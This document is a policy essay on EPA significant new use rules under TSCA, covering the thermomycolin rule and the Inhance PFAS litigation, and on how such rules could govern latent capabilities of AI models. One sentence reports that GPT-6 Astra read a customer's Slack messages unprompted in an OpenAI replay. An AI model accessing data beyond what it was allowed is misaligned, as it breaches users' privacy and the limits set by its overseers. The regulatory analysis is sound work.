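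A favourable finding clears only the company that filed the notice. Another company that wants to do the same thing must file its own, unless EPA amends the rule. EPA makes such amendments in batches. *Modification of Significant New Use Rules of Certain Chemical Substances* (2025), for example, proposed to let anyone begin certain uses that earlier notices had described.

### Why EPA needs a rule as well as an order

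Most new-use rules now follow a section 5 order, which sets conditions on a new chemical but binds only the company that filed the premanufacture notice. EPA's *TSCA Section 5 Premanufacture Review of New Chemical Substances*, which estimates the paperwork burden of these reviews, describes how this leaves a gap. When the company starts production, it informs EPA, which adds the chemical to its inventory of chemicals in American commerce. The chemical is then no longer legally "new", so a competitor can make it without filing a premanufacture notice or following the first company's order.

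Suppose an order forbids company A to put a solvent in consumer products. Company B could still sell the same solvent in floor polish without telling EPA. A significant new use rule would require B to file a notice before departing from A's conditions. EPA's general reason for following an order with a rule, given in its April 2026 proposal, is that everyone who makes or processes the chemical should meet the same standard.

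The rule restricts company B less than the order restricts company A. A must obey the order, which may also require it to run tests. B can follow the same conditions without notifying EPA, or it can notify EPA and argue for different ones. The rule doesn't permanently ban any use, and it can't require B to test the chemical.

Before 2016, EPA could issue an order without following it with a new-use rule, and it often did. By June of that year it had issued 1,729 consent orders, which are section 5 orders negotiated with the company, and had followed 764 of them with a rule, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. Congress then required EPA, within 90 days of an order, either to start work on a new-use rule that reflects the order's restrictions or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

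### Naming uses or policing departures

EPA can write a rule that names the particular uses it is worried about. In July 2020 it issued one on certain long-chain PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals. Companies may not import them as part of a "surface coating" on articles such as carpet, furniture and car parts until EPA has reviewed the use. Chemical Processing's *EPA Announces Blockbuster PFAS Actions* reports that EPA narrowed the meaning of "surface coating" in a compliance guide published in January 2021, in the last days of one administration, and withdrew the guide under the next because it believed the guide weakened the rule.

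EPA also keeps a standard list of new uses that it can incorporate into a rule by reference. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reprints part of the list, which includes using a chemical as a powder, solid, liquid or gas, and making more of it in a year than an order allows. Under one entry, exceeding a stated annual volume is a new use unless the manufacturer has first submitted specified health or environmental studies. A company can therefore begin production without the studies, but needs them before it exceeds that volume.

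The other method starts from the conditions EPA has accepted and treats any departure from them as new. EPA drafts most of its recent rules this way because an order already supplies the conditions. The 2025 batch covers a resin that companies may use only in two-component adhesives and protective coatings for marine and infrastructure work. Any other use, including one EPA did not foresee, is a significant new use.

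In the Korean case, a rule that named dangerous uses of PHMG would have helped only if somebody had thought of humidifiers in 1996. Treating every use except carpet treatment as new would have covered humidifiers even if nobody had foreseen that use. A condition about exposure would also have covered them. The 2025 batch has several such conditions; for some of its chemicals, use "in any manner that results in inhalation exposure" requires notice.

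Requiring notice for every departure from an order's conditions can force a company to file over a harmless change, since EPA has not yet considered which departures matter. The requirement also covers only the conditions that EPA thought to write down. If an order limits the concentration of a chemical in detergent but does not limit the products it may go into, a company can put the chemical in face cream at the same concentration without giving notice.

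Some rules are partly secret because a company can claim its chemical's identity, production limit or even designated use as confidential business information. Another company must then show EPA that it genuinely intends to make or process the chemical before EPA will tell it whether the rule covers its plans.

### A worked example: thermomycolin

Thermomycolin is an enzyme for laundry and dishwashing detergents. It originally comes from one fungus, but its producers obtain it from a different, genetically modified fungus. EPA had little direct evidence about the enzyme's dangers, so it compared thermomycolin with similar substances. It concluded that thermomycolin might irritate the skin, eyes and airways, cause respiratory allergies, and harm aquatic life at concentrations above two parts per billion. EPA therefore found that the enzyme "may present" an unreasonable risk and issued an order.

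The order took effect on 16 May 2024. EPA proposed the matching rule on 4 April 2025, nearly eleven months later and well past the 90-day mark, and the final rule took effect on 5 January 2026. A company must now notify EPA before it does any of the following:

- makes the enzyme in the United States, or imports it in anything but a liquid formulation
- processes it for consumer products, or uses it in them, at 0.1% or more by weight
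- releases it, or waste containing it, into water during processing without first deactivating it
- handles it without the specified protection for workers or the specified hazard warnings

To deactivate the enzyme, a company must lower the pH to 2 or below and keep it there for 30 minutes. A factory that blends detergent concentrate, for example, might rinse its mixing tank at the end of each shift. If the workers acidify the rinse water to pH 2 and wait half an hour before draining it, the factory needs no permission. If they stop at pH 3, or drain the tank after 20 minutes, the factory has begun a significant new use without giving notice. In law, "use" covers manufacture, processing and disposal, so leaving out a precaution can qualify, even though people would not ordinarily call that a use of the enzyme.

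The thermomycolin condition is easy to check. An inspector needs the pH readings and the times, and does not have to find the enzyme in a river or prove that it harmed fish. For a surfactant in the same batch of rules, EPA instead set a limit of 142 parts per billion in surface water. A factory that uses the surfactant may choose how to stay below the limit, but it has to estimate how far its waste will be diluted. The thermomycolin rule is clearer but less flexible, because a company that could destroy the enzyme just as well by another method would have to file a notice before relying on that method.

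The rule does not apply to formulations that contain 0.1% of the enzyme or less, and its restriction on releases to water covers only processing. A household can therefore pour dilute detergent down the drain. A manufacturer that wants to make a stronger consumer product has to file a notice with EPA, which has said that tests of eye and skin irritation, effects on the lungs, and toxicity to aquatic life would help.

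### The dispute over "reasonably foreseen" uses

EPA has to consider a new chemical's "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as its intended ones. But under a framework it adopted in 2017, if the intended uses looked safe and only some other foreseeable use was worrying, EPA would clear the chemical without an order and propose a new-use rule to cover that use.

There is a fair case for using a significant new use rule. Once the rule is in force, nobody can lawfully begin the use that raises concern without a review, and the rule binds every manufacturer from the start. A company that intends only a safe use does not have to negotiate an order about what others might do.

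In December 2019, Schwarz and Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, criticized the policy in *When will EPA fully explain and legally justify its reviews*. They argued that the law required EPA to assess intended and foreseeable uses together, partly because the same person may be exposed through several of them. They also objected that EPA can demand tests through an order but not through a new-use rule. By their count, EPA had cleared 247 chemicals since late July 2018 and completed only 60 consent orders begun after the policy changed. More than 60 of the 247 clearances relied on new-use rules that EPA proposed at about the same time.

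They also described a practice that had affected at least 84 chemicals. EPA would clear a chemical without mentioning any rule, then propose one months later while maintaining that the uses it covered were not reasonably foreseen. This seems contradictory, because writing a rule against a use suggests that officials could reasonably foresee it. For example, the maker of one chemical that was highly toxic to aquatic life said it did not intend to release more than 3 parts per billion to water. EPA cleared the chemical, then designated any release above that level as a new use.

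Timing is the weakest part of EPA's case. Until a rule takes effect, nobody has to notify EPA before beginning the use. EPA's *Recent Activities for the New Chemicals Program*, a log of its decisions, includes a group of rules for chemicals cleared in this way that EPA proposed in December 2019 and finalized in January 2025. A company that began one of the listed uses in early 2020 could lawfully have continued for five years without a review before having to stop in 2025. The arrangement would have been much easier to defend if the rules had taken effect on the day EPA cleared the chemicals.

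In March 2021, EPA said it would stop clearing chemicals in this way and would issue an order whenever one or more uses might present an unreasonable risk, according to *EPA to Update TSCA New Chemicals Program* (2021), a notice from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows the effect. EPA allowed 267 chemicals and new uses onto the market without restrictions in fiscal year 2019, and 34 in fiscal year 2022.

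The change has survived another presidential transition. In its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 findings of "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" in roughly the first half of 2026. But Congress may reopen the dispute. Arnold & Porter, another law firm, reports in *The Chemical Compound* (2026) that a draft House bill would let EPA use new-use rules in place of section 5 orders. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by mid-year.

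### Canada's version

Canada has similar "significant new activity" provisions in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999. The environment and health ministers may apply them when they suspect that a new activity could make a substance toxic as the act defines it. They therefore need some suspicion of harm, whereas EPA can act on the likely change in exposure. An activity can qualify because it would release significantly more of the substance or release it in a significantly different way.

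The Canadian duty to notify applies even to businesses that only use a substance, while the American duty applies to those that manufacture, import or process it. But a Canadian company may go ahead if the assessment period ends without government action, as American companies could before 2016.

### Why companies file so few notices

EPA publishes separate figures for the periods before and after the 2016 amendments. The middle row of the table adds up the yearly figures for the earlier period.

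| Period | New-use notices | Premanufacture notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 to June 2016 (EPA's total) | 56 | 40,151 |
| Fiscal year 2010 to June 2016 | 50 | 3,890 |
| June 2016 to 1 April 2025 | 100 | 2,385 |

The last two rows overlap slightly because EPA's later figures include cases that were already under review in June 2016. The total of 56 is a more serious problem. If 50 of those notices arrived after September 2009, companies filed only six in the preceding thirty years. The rows of EPA's table add up to its grand total only if the number is 56, so it is not a simple misprint. Companies may have filed almost nothing before 2010, or the total may leave out older notices. EPA does not explain the total, so the yearly figures are a safer guide.

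EPA receives few significant new use notices. It received 7, 9, 9, 23 and 7 in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, and its paperwork estimate assumes 9 a year. By June 2016 it had issued 1,557 new-use rules after premanufacture reviews, so nine notices a year is about one for every 170 rules, without counting any rule made since. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA published 64 final rules and 56 proposed ones in the first half of 2026. Those 64 final rules outnumber the 55 notices it received in the five fiscal years.

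Significant new use notices are rare partly because many of the chemicals that companies report to EPA never reach the market. By June 2016, the agency had received 40,151 premanufacture notices but only 14,206 notices that production had begun. A rule about a chemical that nobody makes will not produce any new-use notices, and a company that is content with the existing conditions has no reason to file one. Notices could therefore be rare even if every company obeyed the law.

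Deterrence probably accounts for some of the rest, although the fee does not. Companies pay the same $37,000 for a premanufacture notice and file well over a hundred of those a year, but they can hope to gain more from one because it can lead to a new product. A company that files a new-use notice is asking EPA to approve a use the agency has already marked for scrutiny, and if EPA later amends the rule for everyone, competitors benefit from evidence that the first company paid for. Companies also have a history of giving up when they expect restrictions. Before the 2016 amendments, they withdrew 2,082 premanufacture notices when faced with EPA action, more than the number of consent orders EPA issued.

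EPA rarely refuses a submission outright. Of the 2,267 reviews of new chemicals, new microorganisms and new uses that it completed between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA classed 23 as not allowed on the market, at least until the company supplied more information, and a court later vacated nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 466. EPA does not report new-use notices separately, so their success rate could be lower. But it has repeatedly proposed to relax rules after reviewing such notices, which it would have no reason to do if it always refused them. For a small business that cannot pay for the tests or wait for a decision, a rule may still have the same effect as a ban.

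Undetected breach is the hardest explanation to assess. Much of what the rules cover happens inside factories, where only the company knows, for example, how long the rinse water stood in the tank. The thermomycolin rule requires companies to keep records, but these reveal a breach only if an inspector reads them. Some companies may also break a rule without knowing that it exists, because the chemical's identity is confidential. EPA acknowledged a version of this problem in its 2024 procedural rule, which lets it tell companies that make small amounts of a confidential chemical under an exemption that a new-use rule covers the chemical.

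EPA has alleged at least one recent breach. Its 2026 complaint against the importer Wego includes claims about premanufacture and new-use notices, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). Private groups had already sued over the company's chemical reporting, and one of them settled with Wego in 2025. A single complaint cannot show how common breaches are, and neither can the number of notices, which would be low whether companies obeyed the rules or ignored them. To find out, EPA would have to inspect a random sample of the companies that handle these chemicals and check whether they follow the rules' conditions.

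## Old uses with newly found dangers: the Inhance case

EPA's July 2020 rule on long-chain PFAS led to a court fight over a use that was decades old but that EPA had only just noticed. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, had fluorinated plastic containers by the same process since 1983, as Judge Wilson recounts in *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024). The treatment forms a barrier that keeps the contents in and other substances out, but it also unintentionally creates long-chain PFAS. Borst (2024), in *Judge rejects enviro push for EPA ban on some ‘forever chemicals’ production*, reports that Inhance has 11 American plants and treats about 200 million containers a year, which commonly hold pesticides, gasoline or cleaning products.

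### How a process from 1983 came under a rule from 2020

EPA proposed the rule in January 2015. The agency said it would not designate ongoing uses as new, and it asked companies to declare theirs. The proposal listed industries the rule might affect, including carpet mills, chemical manufacturers and oil refineries, and the final rule had a longer list. Neither list included companies that fluorinate plastic. EPA exempted the ongoing uses that companies had declared, and the rule took effect without a challenge.

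Two months after issuing the final rule, EPA learned that a mosquito insecticide contained PFAS, according to its chronology (EPA 2024). The agency traced the chemicals to the insecticide's container, which Inhance had fluorinated, and announced in March 2021 that they could migrate from such containers into the liquids inside. A year later it sent Inhance a notice of violation. Inhance could have changed its process to avoid making PFAS or stopped the fluorination that produced them, but it did neither. In December 2022 it filed significant new use notices covering nine PFAS while maintaining that the rule did not apply to it. The government sued it in Pennsylvania the same month.

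EPA ruled on the notices in December 2023. It found that three of the nine chemicals, perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and two related acids known as PFNA and PFDA, presented an unreasonable risk that only a ban on making them could prevent. It found that the other six might present such a risk, so it ordered Inhance to stop making those as well, at least until the company had done more tests. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court suspended the orders while it considered the case, and vacated them on 21 March 2024.

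### Two meanings of "new"

TSCA does not define "new", so both sides relied on dictionary definitions. Inhance cited current dictionaries, which define the word as "having recently come into existence" or "not previously existing". EPA cited editions from 1976 and 1978, close to the date of the act, which also include "not previously known". Inhance read "new" to exclude any use people were already engaged in, while EPA read it to include any use EPA had not known about.

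Judge Wilson thought Inhance's reading fitted the statute better. TSCA requires a company to give notice before it begins a new use, which is impossible for a process that started in 1983. The factors EPA must weigh also concern the future, including the "projected" volume of a chemical and the "reasonably anticipated" ways of making it. Section 6 of the act lets EPA restrict any chemical, old or new, but only after weighing the costs and benefits, while section 5, which covers new chemicals and new uses, doesn't require that step. If EPA could call a use new because the agency had only just discovered it, it could therefore close an established business without considering the cost.

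Judge Wilson's other ground was fair notice, which the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires. A company must be able to find out that a rule applies to it before the government punishes it for a breach. He wrote that the law does not expect a company to foresee regulation with "the aid of a psychic". EPA replied that it had invited companies to declare their ongoing uses and that Inhance had not done so. But neither Inhance nor EPA knew that the company was making PFAS, and nothing in the lists of affected industries would have prompted it to check.

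EPA's position was defensible, since it cannot exempt uses that nobody tells it about, and companies have less reason to come forward if undeclared uses are exempt anyway. But in effect, EPA had promised to exempt ongoing uses and then exempted only those that companies had declared.

The opinion dates the discovery to March 2022, a year after EPA's announcement about the containers. This may be an error, but it hardly affects the result, because EPA had stopped taking declarations before anyone told it about the insecticide. Knowledge would matter more if a company had known about its by-product in 2015 and kept quiet. That company could hardly complain of unfair surprise, but its process would still be decades old, and the court's reading of the statute would apparently still protect it.

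One of the three judges agreed only with the outcome, so two endorsed the reasoning. The court did not decide whether EPA was right about the danger.

### What has happened since

The court stressed that EPA could still regulate Inhance under section 6 after weighing costs and benefits, and Inhance conceded this. EPA could also have continued its Pennsylvania case, since a court there need not follow the Fifth Circuit. Bob Sussman, a former EPA deputy administrator who has represented two of the groups campaigning against the containers, made this point in PEER's *EPA ditches forever chemicals suit*, which reports that EPA dropped the case.

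In April 2024 seven environmental and health groups petitioned EPA to ban the three most dangerous by-products under section 6. They relied on the risk assessment from EPA's review of Inhance's notices and on one of the orders the court had vacated. EPA granted the petition on 10 July. In its letter, *Petition ID No. 001880* (2024), EPA accepted that evidence and noted that the court had not addressed the risk assessment's conclusions. The new-use review had therefore produced useful evidence even though the orders failed. But EPA promised only to begin "an appropriate proceeding" and did not commit to a particular outcome.

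EPA began by requesting comment on how many fluorinated containers there are, what people use them for, what could replace the fluorination process and how to reduce the risk. The request, *Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Risk Management* (Federal Register, 30 September 2024), received 38,450 comments. EPA needs such facts for the weighing that section 6 requires. According to a legal memo reposted by IHMM, which certifies hazardous-materials managers, it is unclear whether EPA can move straight to rulemaking on the available facts.

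Two of the groups, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Center for Environmental Health, had meanwhile sued to make EPA act faster. Bergeson and Hutton date the suit to 25 July 2024, fifteen days after EPA granted the petition. In December a judge in Washington dismissed it, holding that EPA's published request for comment satisfied any duty to start regulating PFOA. On 1 May 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Neither group has members in the usual sense, and Desharnais, in *D.C. Circuit Rejects Proposed Expansion of Associational Standing*, explains that the judges would not let them sue on behalf of their "board members, supporters, and staff". The appeals court therefore did not decide whether requesting comment was enough to meet any such duty.

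No proposed rule seems to have followed. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes PFAS Rulemakings* lists ten items from the government's July 2026 agenda, and none concerns fluorinated containers. One would rescind the drinking-water limit for PFNA, a chemical EPA had tried to stop Inhance from making. Beveridge & Diamond's mid-2026 survey covers the section 6 rules EPA is working on and does not mention the containers either.

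In September 2026, EPA corrected its website after a complaint from PEER. It removed a statement that companies had phased out the manufacture and import of PFOA in the United States, and wrote instead that companies "may" produce, import and use quantities of it. PEER's *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026) treats this as an admission that production continues, which goes slightly further than EPA's wording. It also says that EPA is resisting PEER's efforts to stop the fluorinated containers. If Inhance has kept up its old rate, it has fluorinated more than half a billion containers since the ruling.

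### Latent capabilities under a new-use rule

A capability that was in a model's weights at release, but that someone discovers months later, resembles Inhance's by-product because the developer has changed nothing and only the knowledge is new. The tools needed for the discovery may also arrive late. EPA released a method for detecting 28 PFAS in oily liquids in September 2021, more than a year after its rule, and one for testing container walls directly in February 2024. Methods for eliciting a model's capabilities likewise keep improving after people have started using it.

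Suppose a law listed using an AI model to break into well-defended networks as a significant new use. A developer releases a model in March, the cut-off for ongoing uses falls in June, and in September researchers show that the model can break into such networks. On the Fifth Circuit's reading, whether this use counted as new would depend on what people had done with the model before June, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

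If some customers had already used the model for authorized break-ins, as security testers do, that use would be ongoing and the rule would not cover it. This is quite likely with a popular model. If one user in ten million had tried, a model with 100 million users would have had about ten such users. Some might be criminals, so a statute would at least have to provide that only lawful uses count as ongoing. A developer that hosts its model could search its records for earlier attempts, but nobody could establish what people had done with downloaded weights.

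If nobody had tried the hacking skill, the comparison with Inhance is weaker. Inhance was making PFAS whether or not anyone tested the containers, whereas a hacking skill that no one has used has not yet hurt anybody. The first person to use it would begin a new use, even by the court's definition. But that person, who might be an attacker, would then be the one who had to give notice. The developer would still be offering the same weights for the same purposes as in March, so it would have no new use of its own to report.

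Harmful conduct that nobody requested is a closer match for the by-product. If a released model read a customer's Slack messages without asking, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's replay, the customer would still be using the model for ordinary debugging, which a list of new uses would probably not cover.

One can object that capabilities seldom appear on their own. Somebody connects a tool, writes better agent software or fine-tunes the model, and each of these changes can be dated. On this view, the change creates a new use, and the Inhance ruling poses no difficulty because the case concerned a process that had not changed in forty years.

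The objection seems right for fine-tuning that adds a skill and for connecting a model to a power plant. It is less clear for fine-tuning that only removes refusals, since the model already had the skill. There is still a decent argument that this use is new, because it gives many more people access to the skill, and TSCA requires EPA to consider how much a use changes or increases exposure.

The objection is harder to sustain for agent software. A developer could answer that customers had used the model for security testing since its release and that better software only helps them do the same job well. This would be hard to disprove, because when a model succeeds with new software, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with the old software after another thousand attempts. Better prompts are even harder to treat as a new use, since the user has only typed something different, and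 few people would think to notify a regulator of that.

Two years passed between EPA's notice of violation and the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which settled what "new" means without examining the risk assessment. An AI developer could similarly delay a decision about danger by disputing whether a capability was new.

### Three possible repairs

A legislature could replace the idea of a new use with a closed list of permitted uses, as on a pesticide label. Any use off the list would require notice, however old it was. This works best if the regulator writes the list before the product goes on sale. The 2020 PFAS rule came fairly close to a closed list, since EPA exempted the uses that companies had declared and treated the rest as new, but it failed against a practice older than the list. AI models that are already public would present the same problem.

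A closed list of permitted uses would also have to be either very long or very general for a model that people use for everything from recipes to software. A list that permits "programming" would in practice also permit much of the work of writing a cyberattack. In Inhance's case, the list might well have permitted "fluorinated containers for pesticides", and no one would have noticed the PFAS. A list could be more useful for limiting which systems a model is connected to. It could clear a model for office work but not for running industrial equipment without supervision.

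Requiring companies to declare their present uses would give the regulator a record for checking later claims that a use is old. EPA's 2015 invitation had this purpose, but it could not reach Inhance because companies can declare only the uses they know about. AI companies could easily declare what they have connected a model to, but not skills that no one has found in it. A better rule would name everyone it covers and allow late declarations. A company that discovered an undeclared use could report it within, say, 30 days and continue under temporary conditions while the regulator decided. Inhance could then have come forward in 2021 without first having to win a dispute over whether its use was new.

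Only a trigger based on new knowledge directly covers a capability that everyone had missed. It would write EPA's definition explicitly into the statute. The developer would have to notify the regulator once it had good evidence that a released model could do something on a list of dangerous capabilities, whether the ability was newly acquired or had been there all along. Such a law would avoid the Fifth Circuit's objection to the wording of TSCA. It would probably also give fair notice, if the list were public and nobody were in breach for the period before they knew.

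The court's concern about cost would remain, because by then people would be relying on the model. But that concern might be easier to address than in Inhance's case, where EPA saw no remedy short of a ban. The developer of a hosted model can sometimes block one kind of request and keep the rest of the service running, though in June 2026 Anthropic closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to everyone. Since it would be too late to make anyone wait before starting, the law would have to state what the developer must do while the regulator decides.

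A knowledge trigger also gives developers a reason not to test their models after release. Inhance's ignorance seems to have been genuine, and it helped the company in court. A developer that expected the same treatment might test as little as possible, so the rule would also need to require continued testing.

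## What a new-use rule for AI models would have to say

Under any definition of "new," a legislature would still have to decide what an AI rule designates, how to measure it, who files a notice, how long they must wait, and whether customers can keep using the model during that time. The largest developers have already made some of these choices in voluntary safety policies, which name dangerous capabilities and set safeguards for them.

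### The thresholds companies already use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model can reach the High threshold in cybersecurity by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is a good choice because a baseline of current tools would rise with each release, making the next model's help look smaller.

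OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it still used this version's definition of Critical when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain known types of these weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a new type. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers models that automate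 or dramatically accelerate research.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold specifically for hacking, even though hacking was the reason for the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company uses separate safeguards to block most cyber work on its general models.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provided for updating a model's safety case, the written argument that its risks are acceptable, if monitoring after release made that necessary.

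All three policies deal mainly with the decision to release a model. OpenAI's comes closest to a new-use rule, because the company applies its framework again after "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier assessment unreliable. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, and adding significant features. But OpenAI makes these changes itself. For advances made by outsiders, such as better agent software, it promises only to watch for them, reassess its tests "as needed", and review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing. Its rules on testing and safeguards set no deadline for the reassessment or the review, and do not specify whether customers keep access during the review.

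Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months and discuss whether any has crossed a threshold. It must publish an analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A discovery about a model already released triggers neither duty. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so an analysis of a discovery made just after that date could go unpublished for about seven months. Anthropic can choose to act faster, and its policy commits it to "strongly consider" a pause even where no rule requires one.

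Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite made its firmest promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. EPA similarly argues for following an order with a new-use rule so that every manufacturer meets the same standard. A statute would solve this problem better than any company's promise, and Anthropic recommends outside oversight of all the leading developers.

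### What the rule would designate

A drafter could designate a capability, a use, a connection to other systems, or a form of access. For hacking and industrial equipment, the wording might be:

- a capability: breaking into a defended company network without human help
- a use: testing the security of networks for paying clients
- a connection: operating industrial equipment without a person approving each action
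- a form of access: offering the model to unvetted customers without the filters that block cyberattacks

A new-use rule for AI models could cover capabilities, uses or connections to other systems. A capability is closest to the danger, but nobody "begins" one, so the rule would also need an event that triggers it, such as a test result. With that trigger, the rule could cover latent capabilities. A use has a clear beginning, but people attacking a network and people defending it may ask the model for exactly the same thing. Connections are easy to describe and date, but a rule based on them would suit power plants and laboratories better than hacking, for which a model may need only an internet connection.

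Forms of access deserve more attention than they get. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that let security professionals use the company's most capable models with fewer filters than other customers face. Because the developer decides who belongs in each tier, it can notify a regulator before opening one to more people. A rule about access would also work much like EPA's conditions on inhalation.

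For hacking, a rule would probably work best if evidence of the capability triggered the notice and the rule then regulated who has access. For industrial equipment, it would be simpler to designate connecting a model to the equipment as a new use.

The rule must also specify how much evidence is enough to require action. In August, as soon as OpenAI found that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools, without waiting to settle the rating. A law could copy this by requiring a notice and monitoring on weaker evidence and lasting restrictions on stronger evidence.

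But the "cannot rule out" standard may become too easy to meet. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If developers soon cannot rule out any listed capability for any leading model, the standard will no longer help a regulator decide which models to look at first.

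### An invented example: from 0 successes to 6

Suppose a developer hosts a model that a regulator cleared after it failed all ten runs of a network-intrusion test. Four months later, another company publishes new agent software. With that software, the model succeeds in six of ten runs, although its weights have not changed.

Ten runs give only a rough measurement of the success rate. After ten failures, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, using a 95% confidence interval. After six successes in ten runs, it could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Although these ranges overlap, the regulator can be fairly sure that the model has improved, but much less sure by how much. If the software had made no difference, the chance that all six successes among the twenty runs would fall in the second batch is about 1 in 185.

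What the regulator should do then depends on how the rule uses the score:

| The developer must file a notice | After 0 in 10 | After 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| if any run succeeds | No | Yes |
| if at least half the runs succeed | No | Yes |
| if the results show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 50% | No | No; it would take 9 successes |
| unless the results show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10% | Yes; it would take 29 runs without a success | Yes |

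The last two rules use the same confidence level but place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under the third, a model that probably succeeds more often than it fails would not trigger a notice. Under the fourth, ten runs would never have been enough for the regulator to clear the model. The fourth rule seems better for a severe danger, and the extra runs need not cost much. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 on Zero Energy, 29 runs would cost about $12,000, a third of EPA's fee for a new-use notice.

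The rule should also require the developer to report every run. If the true success rate is 60%, a batch of ten has a 17% chance of producing fewer than five successes. A developer allowed to run three batches and submit only the lowest result has a 42% chance of falling below the threshold in the second row.

A rule has to describe the test network's defences as well as the pass mark, because more runs would not fix a badly chosen test. On an easy network, the model might have succeeded with the old software and never been cleared. It might have failed even with the new software on a network as hard as Zero Energy, and then nobody would have filed anything.

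Counting only completed attacks can hide how close a model is to completing one. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's range The Last Ones, and every step must succeed, each independently of the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its runs, and more often than not will score 0 in 10. At 98.4% per step, it will finish 60%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore produce the whole jump in the example. Real attacks allow retries and detours, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they are a good reason to require developers to also report how many steps the model completed.

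Testers must also try hard enough to bring out a model's capabilities. OpenAI aims to test with the strongest settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Its first policy called for using 1% of computation for elicitation, but in 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of adversaries. The general wording is better for a law too, because a fixed figure soon goes out of date. In the example, the general wording would have obliged the developer to use the best software available at the time of clearance, but not software written later.

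TSCA's four factors translate into AI terms as follows. The figures in the last column are as invented as the rest of the example.

| What EPA must weigh | Equivalent for an AI model | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume made and processed | How many people use the model and how many attempts they can afford | Anyone can open an account; at $300 a run, a successful intrusion costs about $500 |
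| Change in the type or form of exposure | Whether the model now acts where it used to advise, or reaches new kinds of user or system | It used to help with single steps and now carries out the whole attack |
| Increase in the size and duration of exposure | How many targets are within reach and how long the model works unattended | One person can start dozens of attacks, each lasting 12 hours |
| Ways of making, processing, distributing and disposing of the chemical | Who hosts the model, what records they keep and whether they can end access | The developer hosts the model and can block requests, but anyone can download the agent software |

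The first three factors favour designation. The fourth is mixed. It matters more for choosing the conditions, because a developer that hosts its model can restrict it without withdrawing it. If the weights had been public, the fourth factor would have favoured designation too.

But all four factors concern exposure, so the answers would be much the same if the new software had made the model good at something harmless, such as filing tax returns. An AI statute should make the severity of the possible harm an explicit fifth factor. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at one company would normally fall far short of that, so a regulator that adopted the definition would have to consider how many break-ins the model makes possible and what kinds of network are exposed.

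### Who files, how long they wait and who keeps access

In the example, the software's publisher started the change, the developer runs the model, and customers decide what to attack. TSCA would place the duty on whoever begins the new use. That would work badly here, because the publisher may never have tested its software on a network intrusion, and many customers could begin the new use on the same day.

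OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes four groups: developers, companies that host and run models, "deployers" that offer applications built on those models, and users. It proposes that governments require each group to secure the systems it controls. Notices could follow the same division. The developer would file about capabilities, since it can test the model with safeguards off. A deployer would file about a designated connection, which the developer may not know about. In the example, the developer would file once it learned of the six successes, even though it had not written the software.

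One decision on a new use should cover every customer who follows the same conditions. EPA clears only the company that filed, which makes sense when each company has its own factory, but with an AI model, thousands of customers would submit the same test results.

Customers would also need a way to find out what the regulator has cleared. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national databases in which developers would register their most capable models before release, describing each model's functions and reporting its test results. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The proposal deliberately excludes licensing, but such a database could also list the designated uses and their conditions. That would avoid one fault of the chemical rules, some of which are so confidential that a company can break them without knowing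 they exist.

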